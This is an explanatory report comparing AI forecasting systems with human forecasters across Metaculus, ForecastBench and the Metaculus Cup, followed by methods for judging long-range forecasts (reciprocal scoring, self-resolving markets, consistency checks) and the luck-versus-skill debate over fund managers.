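Metaculus avoids having to extrapolate by giving people and AI systems the same questions in the same week. In spring 2026, 173 bots (automated forecasting systems) competed on 297 scored questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March and how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus made the comparison in four steps.

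1. It picked about a third of the questions at random and gave them to ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom it had chosen for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts.
2. It kept the Pros' forecasts hidden from the bots, so that no bot could copy them.
3. It ranked the bots on the 198 questions that the Pros had not answered and put the top ten in a team. If it had ranked them on the shared questions, the team would have included bots that had merely been lucky on the questions used for the comparison.
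4. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and compared the two teams on the 99 shared questions.

The score for a question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to the actual outcome and p is the probability the Pro team gave to it. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the whole series. The last column of the table converts each average into the typical ratio of b to p.

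| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Typical b as a share of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.1 | 99.7% |

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, and the interval in the last row is worked back from it.

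The bots' scores showed no clear upward trend over the first four seasons, but rose by about four standard errors between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, which is very unlikely to be luck. In February 2026, Metaculus had projected that AI systems would pass the Pros by mid-2027, though that projection was for models using one standard prompt, which do worse than the best specialised bots.

### What "no significant difference" means

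Neither the spring result nor the summer result is statistically significant, but this doesn't mean the two sides are tied, as Metaculus warns in its spring analysis. The spring interval runs from a Pro lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2, so it excludes a 20-point Pro lead like the one in 2025. The spring season is therefore good evidence that the gap is now small, but almost no evidence about which side is ahead.

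The summer score is closer to zero, but the evidence for near-equality is weaker. Its interval is nearly twice as wide as the spring one and includes a Pro lead of more than 6 points. The p-value of 0.935 reflects both the tiny average gap and considerable noise, and a contest with very few questions could produce one that high even if one side were much better. The change from spring to summer has a p-value of 0.784, so there's no reason to think the bots improved.

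If the Pros' true lead were 1.25 points and the noise were the same as in spring, an 80% chance of detecting that lead would require about 1,650 shared questions. At the present number of questions per season, that would take 17 seasons, or more than five years, and the bots would change in that time.

Other ways of counting favour the Pros, but not all of them are good measures. In spring the Pro team outscored the bot team on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. A worse forecaster can win most questions. Suppose an event has an 80% chance. A forecaster who gives it 90% will beat one who gives it 70% four times out of five, but will have a slightly worse expected log loss, because the penalty is so large when the event doesn't happen.

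The Pros also did better in individual comparisons. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Individual and team results differ partly because combining forecasts helps the bots. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots undoes this gain, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1.

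de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the Pros do too, Metaculus is comparing AI systems with AI-assisted people, and a Pro lead of zero would mean that the people's own contribution made no measurable difference.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AI systems also took second and fifth place. The Cup is a seasonal contest, open to everyone, in which hundreds of entrants forecast events over about four months. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on the ship *MV Hondius* would spread to at least five people who had not been passengers. According to the Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand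 dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is weaker evidence than Metaculus's comparison with its Pros because its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. With hundreds of entrants, the winner is also likely to be both good and lucky. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting startup Preseen, compares recent tournament results to exhibitions rather than stringent head-to-head contests, even though Preseen's own system came third in the spring Cup. Still, other results suggest the win was not a fluke. Three of the top five were AI systems, and Liang's bot was also leading a separate Metaculus contest for AI systems only. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but by August 2026 he thought they were close.

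### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, responded to the parity claim within days. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objections are specific enough to check. Its response, *Not So Fast*, first objects to the age of the human baseline. AI systems improve every few months, but the superforecasters' scores date from July 2024, and people may have become better forecasters since then, particularly with AI assistance.

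The difficulty adjustment is supposed to deal with the other problem, that the questions are different. It works only if beating the market is equally hard on every question. Dominus tested this assumption and found it false, because forecasters come closer to the market on questions where the market itself is uncertain. But when he corrected for the mix of questions the superforecasters answered, their adjusted score changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so the mix had given them no advantage.

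The comparison could also favour the humans if AI trading has made market prices more accurate since 2024, because today's AI systems would then be measured against better prices than the superforecasters were. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that traders are using AI heavily on Kalshi and Polymarket. Nobody has measured how much this has changed the accuracy of prices, so it's unclear which side the frozen baseline helps.

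The published figures are also hard to compare over time. The Institute converts Brier scores into an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, though their forecasts were two years old. Dominus traced the fall to the conversion, which depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, and the pool had become harder. Good Judgment correctly reported a human lead of 80.3 to 75.8 in April, but Cassi had overtaken the superforecasters on this measure by the end of June.

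Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, with many questions and little time, and did not discuss their forecasts or update them when news arrived. The company estimates that each question had about eight forecasters, while its clients usually get 16 or more, working together. It says earlier randomised research showed that teams consistently beat individuals. The comparison could also be unfair to the AI models. A reader commenting on an earlier Forecasting Research Institute update pointed out that the Institute was comparing a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one of the crowd's members.

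Metaculus's contest addresses both objections better than more argument about ForecastBench could, because its Pros are forecasting now, on the same questions as the bots, and can talk to each other. In July, Good Judgment cited the contest in its own favour because the Pros had led every season until then "by a large margin". The spring results, published six weeks later, showed that the margin had nearly gone. Good Judgment could still reply that Metaculus's Pros are not its superforecasters and that the bots were tested on short-term questions.

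It also doubts that the market questions test judgment about new, one-off events, which is what the Institute values them for. Two of the Institute's own examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can approach these with sports and climate statistics.

Finally, with so many AI systems in the contest, one could come out ahead by chance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) summarises a survey in which some superforecasters made this point.

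### Copying the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The Institute found that several language models simply repeated this price, which can get a decent score without any forecasting. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and their median distance from it was half a percentage point.

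Models forecast much better when they are given the price. The Institute runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without it. Dominus calculates that they score about 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. An entrant who submitted the price unchanged would score 70.9, so on average these models did worse by adding their own judgment.

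Most other entries did no better. Dominus tested 527 of them against the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and 442 were significantly less accurate. The test was slightly harsh on entrants, none of whom had received a price that recent. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the main ranking did no better than they would have by copying it. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry was demonstrably better than the market.

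Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before that correction. Dominus argues that the uncorrected figures are fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Institute had chosen as the standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the Institute had singled out because it was leading on largely the same questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about general language models over 25 rounds, and reports that superforecasters did add information. The preprint is unreviewed and was written before the July results.

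The superforecasters had the market prices too, and some referred to them in their explanations. A high correlation with the price doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster may agree with the market. Good Judgment complains that nobody has found out what the leading systems do. It also points to a *Financial Times* test of one AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system matched the market and cited market prices as a main source in its explanations. The test was a backtest covering perhaps a dozen decisions, too few to show much about accuracy.

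Trading profits are evidence that an AI system isn't only copying the market price, since a trader who always agrees with the price has no reason to trade. The startup FutureSearch bets on Kalshi where its AI system disagrees with the market. The Hindustan Times reports that its $100,000 portfolio gained 6% between June and September, though a gain by one firm over three months could easily be luck.

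Whether a system copies matters most for questions that have no market price, such as the manufacturer's question about Brazil.

The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. As far as is publicly known, it had released no results by early December. Good Judgment warned in July that a round like the last one would update the baseline without fixing the underlying flaw. It would prefer a continuous contest with questions from real decision-makers, forecasts that entrants can update, and an open record of who was most accurate.

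### Questions that resolve within months

The best AI systems currently appear to be about as good as strong human forecasters at the kinds of questions these contests ask. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) goes further, rating them equal to or better than the best humans on such questions. It also lists what remains untested, including conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a certain decision is taken. The manufacturer needs this kind of forecast. The Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. It is now using the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

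The contests also provide little evidence about long-range forecasts. Metaculus designs its seasonal questions to resolve within months, and the Cup lasts four months. The Institute includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of those that have resolved so far are among the shortest. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

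## Forecasts that take decades to resolve

In 2026 an AI forecasting system built by the startup FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes putting the question to it after some Silicon Valley philanthropists started a project to end such infections. The forecast took five minutes, cited 212 sources and cost him $8. The reasons it listed were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, that the project's own timetable left little room for trials and approval, and that few people would regularly use a nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. It also included the caution that "Measurement may be impossible." The US has no routine count of colds across the whole population, and the pandemic distorted the years needed as a baseline.

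A forecast for 2040 may never resolve properly, because a government agency that reliably measures the outcome at the time of the forecast may no longer do so when the forecast comes due. Luke Muehlhauser describes this problem in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy.

Even a clear answer in 2040 would do little to show which forecast was better. If infections don't halve, a forecast of 7% gets a Brier score of 0.005 and a forecast of 3.5% gets 0.001, a difference too small to judge by. By the earlier calculation for two forecasters, if the true chance is 7%, telling them apart would take about 820 independent questions of this kind.

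As a check before the question resolves, Alexander compared the 7% answer with two others. An AI system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question's ambiguous wording. The agreement is mildly reassuring. But Alexander explains that AI forecasting systems are usually general models like ChatGPT or Claude with extra software around them, so two of them may make the same mistakes. AI systems have matched strong human forecasters in live contests only on questions that mostly resolve within months. To know how much to trust the 7%, we need evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts have been, or something we can measure today that correlates with later accuracy.

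### How long-range forecasts have done

There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Muehlhauser looked for it in past forecasting exercises and found that many forecasts were too vague to judge and that forecasters rarely said how confident they were. Some studies have still counted how many forecasts came true. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites one in which about 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, against 14% of those for 11 years or more. In another study, reviewers judged technology forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. They found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Without stated probabilities, we can't tell whether the failures were bad forecasts or ones the forecasters knew were unlikely to come true.

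*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses probability forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked 13 specialists and other highly educated people in the first year, and 34 in the second, about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 countries or other actors was to declare itself a nuclear power, with at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change through war, negotiation or secession. Tetlock chose topics that change slowly and left out cases that were too easy, such as a nuclear-armed Iceland. The last forecasts could be checked in 2022.

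Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always forecasts 0%, meaning nothing changes. The other assigns every case the rate at which the event happened over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows the average Brier scores.

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | Always 0% | Always the true share | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
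| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts clearly beat both rules at 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a weapon and 9% to the others, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. On borders, the experts did no better than the non-experts, though both groups beat the simple rules.

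Accuracy fell with time for both borders and nuclear programmes. Part of the fall occurred because more happens in 25 years than in 5, and rare events are easier to score well on. Comparing the forecasts with the rule that uses the true share is fairer. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third below that rule's at 5 and 10 years but only about a tenth below it at 25. The nuclear experts' error was still about half the rule's at 25 years. This suggests that the experts' 1997 knowledge of nuclear programmes was still useful in 2022, after most of what people had known about borders no longer was.

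This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Only three countries in the nuclear set changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998, one after the other, and North Korea in 2006. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered in steps of 10%, so someone who thought the probability was 7% had to write 10%, and 65% of answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues themselves attributed whatever predictability they found to "easy questions in a placid period of history".

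One event could have reversed the ranking of the experts and non-experts. In 1997 the nuclear experts saw a 5% chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years, and the non-experts saw 13%. None were used, so the experts scored better. If nuclear weapons had been used in combat before 2007, the experts' average Brier score on their 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better).

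### The tournament on existential risk

The largest attempt to collect long-range forecasts since then is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some about the year 2100. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the participants did on them.

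Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so that year. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts.

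Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. The median of everybody's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The Institute points out that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which simple rules predict well.

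These 38 questions had horizons of three years or less, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts for 2100 are. The organisers hoped they would at least show whose long-range forecasts to trust. For example, if the people with the best short-run scores had all thought extinction unlikely, that would have been a reason to think so too. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk were all close to zero, so the scores gave no reason to prefer one view over another. Short-run skill may still help with long-range forecasts, but nobody has scored those yet. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

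FutureSearch's system described halving infections in 14 years as an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". Its 7% forecast for 2040 therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves, which is what the superforecasters of 2022 misjudged most.

### Nearer questions

When an outcome is far off, a forecast can be checked against a nearer outcome that should change it. Tetlock and colleagues give a made-up example from 1997. One forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the North Korean regime will survive for ten years, and a 90% chance that it will build a bomb if it does. Another thinks there is a 90% chance that it will survive, and a 20% chance that it will build a bomb if it does. Assuming a fallen regime builds no bomb, both put the overall chance of a bomb at 18%.

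These forecasters give the same number but reason differently. If the regime survives until near the end of the ten years, the first forecaster's probability should be close to 90% and the second's close to 20%. The regime did survive, and North Korea tested a weapon in 2006. A client who had asked both forecasters to put their reasoning in numbers could have scored their survival forecasts early, and would have known what probability each should give afterwards. The same applies to the two AI systems that gave 7% and 8.8%, which may have reached similar figures through quite different reasoning.

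The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. One side put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. They worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their beliefs the most.

A question that resolves sooner can test only part of the forecast. In the example, the regime's survival or collapse tests the two forecasters' probabilities of survival, 20% and 90%, but not their predictions of what would follow if it survived. Economists who judge policies by early measurements have the same difficulty. Nobody can yet measure how well answers in 2030 indicate the accuracy of forecasts about 2100, because the outcomes for 2100 are unknown.

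### Paying forecasters to predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a way to check forecasts without knowing the outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks both groups the same questions. Each forecaster's prize shrinks with the square of the difference between her forecast and the other group's median. If that median is 7%, a forecast of 9% is off by 2 percentage points and one of 20% is off by 13.

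A forecaster who is rewarded for predicting another group's answer has a reason to report her honest opinion only if she expects that group to work hard at finding the truth. Her best guess at its answer is then her own best guess at the truth. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the careful work, and the prize is worth the effort, the only stable result is that all three do it.

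Private information is another difficulty. A forecaster who has read a useful article in a little-known language scores best by ignoring it if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each person on a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that the whole team misses it is about 0.5%.

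Researchers tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment on questions that did resolve. Forecasters under this method were about as accurate as forecasters scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with neither incentive. This is the best evidence for any of the substitutes, because it measures accuracy directly. But the questions all resolved soon enough to score, so the experiment can't show that the method works over 25 years.

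The researchers then asked superforecasters how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. If asked for the death toll with and without a mask order, a forecaster who thinks masks save lives may still forecast more deaths with the order, because she expects the government to issue one only if the epidemic is bad. Karger and colleagues instead told forecasters to assume that the policy started immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can ever observe the answer to that question, so ordinary scoring can't be used, but one group can still be scored on how well it predicts the other's median. The forecasters' rankings of the policies converged. The researchers judge that the rankings hold up in hindsight, though hindsight is a much looser test than the experiment.

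Reciprocal scoring is weak when both groups make the same mistake. Suppose a superforecaster in 2022 had believed there was a 30% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, while the other group's median was 2%. Reciprocal scoring would have rewarded her for saying 2%. Once AI reached that level, this answer would have given her a worse Brier score on the real outcome, 0.96 instead of 0.49. Karger and colleagues argue that choosing forecasters with strong records makes such shared bias unlikely. But the tournament included forecasters with such records, and as a group they still underestimated AI progress.

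### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Reciprocal scoring needs two groups and produces two median forecasts. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that combines all participants' information into one forecast and, like reciprocal scoring, pays them without needing to observe the outcome.

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and states her own.
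2. After every forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome. Each earlier forecaster earns money if her forecast was closer to it than her predecessor's, and loses money if it was further away.
4. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

Closeness is measured with the log score. If the last forecast is r, the predecessor's was p and hers is q, she receives a stake times

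r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

If a trader lowers the forecast for 2040 from 10% to 7% and the market later closes at 6%, she earns about $9 on a $1,000 stake. If she had raised it to 15%, she would have lost about $29.

Srinivasan and colleagues think the last forecast can stand in for the truth because the person making it has seen all the others and should know more than anyone before her. Forecasters near the end receive a flat fee because they might otherwise profit by misleading her. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody improves on it, so nobody earns a reward for improvement.

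Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everybody else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start from the same beliefs and have information that is independent given the outcome. Ordinary prediction markets need the last assumption too. Twenty AI systems that run on the same general model and read the same websites would violate it. If they all relied on the same mistaken report, the last forecast would contain the mistake and the market would pay the other systems for agreeing with it.

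There is much less evidence from practice than from proofs. Srinivasan and colleagues describe tests of these methods as few, with mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, discusses one case that seems to support them. In a study published in 2019, researchers ran a market on which scientific findings would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders based on the final prices, and the market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had believed that the real results would decide their winnings, so their accuracy is no evidence for markets that settle on their own prices. According to the review, an ordinary market settled at its own closing price is also a bubble, since nothing outside the market determines what a contract is worth. The random ending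 and the flat fee are meant to solve this problem, but it is not yet known whether they do so with real traders.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

A language model can answer thousands of related questions in an afternoon, which makes a different kind of check possible. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models logically linked questions separately and looked for contradictions. They used ten kinds of check. Applied to the 2040 question, three of them would be:

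- the chance that infections halve and the chance that they don't must add up to 100%;
- the chance that they halve by 2035 can't be higher than the chance that they halve by 2040;
- the chance that a nasal spray succeeds in trials, times the chance that infections halve if it does, must equal the chance that both happen.

To measure how bad a contradiction is, Paleka and colleagues work out how much a bettor could be certain of winning from it. Suppose a model gives 7% to infections halving and 85% to their not halving. A bettor who can buy a $1 bet on each at those prices pays 92 cents and is sure to collect $1. The researchers' measure supposes a market that moves its prices as people bet. For two opposite questions with probabilities a and b, the certain profit is

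−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

which is zero when a and b add up to 1. For 7% and 85% it is 0.017. Paleka and colleagues count anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure, which is about what a forecaster gets for giving 50% and 60% to two opposite outcomes. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models when they ran the tests, failed this check on more than half of the question pairs.

They then used resolved questions to test whether consistent models are also accurate. One set came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the researchers generated the other from news articles. The table shows how strongly the size of the contradictions correlated with the Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no match.

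| Measure | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposite questions | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row is a baseline for the others, because better models tend to do better at everything, and even scores on a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting correlate with forecasting accuracy. On this measure, the ten checks together correlate with accuracy only slightly more strongly than the exam does, though a second measure gave higher correlations (0.85 and 0.66). The check on conditional probabilities, the third in the list above, is the most promising because it did well on both sets. However, the researchers tested few models and warn that the pattern may not hold for later ones.

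They also tried to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several related questions and replaced its answers with the nearest set of probabilities that didn't contradict each other. The model became more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. So consistency may accompany good forecasting without causing it. A developer who rewarded a model for consistency in training could get a model that passes the checks and forecasts no better. A model that answers 50% to everything already passes several of them, including the check on opposite questions. It fails the conditional check because, if one event has a 50% chance and a second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance of both is 25%.

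Tetlock and colleagues compared their forecasters' 10- and 25-year answers with what their 5-year answers implied if the yearly chance of an event stayed constant. A constant 1% chance each year, for instance, gives a 63% chance over a century. They report that the nuclear experts, who were the more accurate forecasters, also came closest to the implied answers, but the difference between experts and non-experts was not statistically significant.

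Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve in 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Once those questions resolve, researchers can test directly whether the models that contradicted themselves least in 2024 also made the most accurate forecasts four years ahead.

Forecasts can score perfectly on such checks and still be badly wrong. Suppose a large trial of a nasal spray ends in 2032, and two forecasters give the following answers in 2026.

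| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| The trial succeeds | 20% | 90% |
| Infections halve by 2040 if it succeeds | 25% | 75% |
| Infections halve by 2040 if it fails | 2.5% | 25% |
| Infections halve by 2040 | 7% | 70% |

In each column the last figure follows exactly from the three above it, so both forecasters are consistent and no bettor could guarantee a profit against either. But at least one of them is far from the truth. The trial's result will be the earliest evidence anyone could have about which of them to believe. If the trial fails, Forecaster A will have a Brier score of 0.04 on it and Forecaster B will have 0.81.

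## Fund managers and trading models: skill or luck

Economists have argued for decades over whether successful fund managers are skilled or lucky, and developers who let language models trade shares now face the same question. The question is hard even though profits are easy to measure. Unlike a forecast for 2040, an investment in listed shares can be valued the same day, and a computer can calculate the profit without human judgment.

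### Alpha and the years it takes to show

Most share portfolios make money when the market rises, so analysts first remove the part of a fund's return that anyone could have earned by holding the market. Suppose that in one year cash earned 3%, the market 10% and a fund 12%. Suppose also that the fund has a beta of 1.2, meaning that it tends to beat cash by 1.2 points for each point by which the market does. Market exposure then explains a return of 3 + 1.2 × 7 = 11.4%. The remaining 0.6 points are the fund's alpha. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Luck versus Skill*, point out that a fund can raise its return by borrowing money to buy more shares. That takes no skill, because investors could borrow and buy an index fund themselves.

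One year's alpha is mostly noise. The usual measure of a manager's skill relative to that noise is the information ratio, the yearly alpha divided by its yearly variation. Write α for the true yearly alpha, σ for the standard deviation of the yearly return that market exposure doesn't explain, and T for the number of years. The average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. The t-statistic, which counts how many standard errors the alpha is from zero, should therefore come out at about

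t = α ÷ (σ/√T) = (α/σ) × √T = information ratio × √T.

A manager with an alpha of 2% and a variation of 4% has an information ratio of 0.5, so the expected t reaches 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance, after 16 years. Even then, luck will leave the measured t below 2 about half the time. The last column of the table shows how long it takes to have an 80% chance of passing the threshold.

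| Information ratio | Years until the expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | about 125 |
| 0.5 | 16 | about 31 |
| 1 | 4 | about 8 |
| 2 | 1 | about 2 |

Checking a fund's price every day doesn't help an investor judge the manager's skill any sooner. A month contains a twelfth of the year's alpha but 29% of its noise (1/√12), so it is much weaker evidence than a year. Twelve independent months together provide exactly as much evidence as the one yearly figure.

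### The best of a hundred managers

Clients usually compare many records and hire a manager near the top, rather than picking one at random and then waiting 16 years. Suppose 100 managers have no skill and their results are independent. The chance that at least one of them has a t above 2 is 90%. The highest t among the 100 has a median of 2.46 and an average of 2.51. These figures follow from the chance that all 100 have a t below x, which is Φ(x)^100, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single manager does.

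A t of 2.5 would therefore be impressive for a manager the client had picked beforehand, since luck alone would produce it about once in 160 cases, but the best of 100 managers would normally reach it by luck. To keep the chance of hiring a lucky manager at 5%, the client would have to require a t of about 3.3, which a manager with an information ratio of 0.5 would be expected to take 43 years to reach.

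Combining several winners makes luck look more like skill. Harvey's *Lucky Factors Presentation* (2015) shows 200 computer-generated return series with a true average of zero and a volatility of 15%. An equal mix of the ten best has a t-statistic of 4.5, because mixing them cancels much of the random movement but keeps the lucky averages that got those ten series chosen.

### What mutual-fund records show

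*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) is the best-known study of luck and skill among fund managers. Its main sample was 3,156 actively managed US share funds between January 1984 and September 2006. Fama and French measured each fund's alpha, the return left after subtracting what it earned from exposure to the overall market, small companies, and companies whose shares were cheap relative to book value. In some tests they also subtracted the return from exposure to shares that had recently done well.

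The average dollar in these funds had an alpha of 0.13% a year before the funds' expenses and −0.81% after them. Fama and French regard this as close to an accounting necessity. If investors who simply hold the market have an alpha of zero, the combined alpha of all other investors must also be zero before costs, so active investors can gain only at each other's expense.

An average of zero could still hide some very good managers. To find out, Fama and French simulated a world without them:

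1. They subtracted each fund's measured alpha from its monthly returns, so that every fund's true alpha was zero.
2. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in their sample, allowing repeats, and used the same months for all funds. This preserved the tendency of funds to do well or badly together.
3. They worked out each fund's t in the shuffled history and ranked the funds.
4. They did this 10,000 times and compared the average ranking with the real one.

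The table gives their results for the full sample. A fund at the 90th percentile, for example, has a higher t than 90% of the others.

| Percentile of funds | t if every true alpha were zero | Actual t after expenses | Actual t before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

Before expenses, the best funds did better than luck would explain, so some managers seem to have skill. After expenses, only about the top 2% did as well as would be expected if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs, and the rest did worse. Funds near the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year over their time in the sample, but Fama and French think most of them had a negative true alpha after expenses. They believe the top few percent include some good managers, but that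 nobody can tell them from the lucky bad ones. They expect cheap index funds to do about as well in future as the top 3% of past winners.

The noise in fund returns is large compared with the differences in skill. Fama and French estimate that true alphas before expenses have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, while the average standard error of a single fund's measured alpha is 3.4%. The best guess of a fund's true alpha is then 1.25² ÷ (1.25² + 3.4²), or about 12%, of its measured alpha. A fund that beat its benchmark by 6.8% a year, two standard errors above zero, probably has a true alpha of about 0.8%, slightly less than the expenses on the average dollar invested. Taking these averages at face value, a fund with a true alpha of 1.25% would need a record of roughly 280 years, about 30 times the average fund's 112 months, to reach an expected t of 2.

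Kosowski and colleagues read the same kind of data more favourably. In a 2006 study of 1,788 funds over 1975–2002, they concluded that some managers have superior skill. According to *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, they calculated that luck alone would give nine of the funds an alpha of 10% a year over five years, but found that 29 had achieved it.

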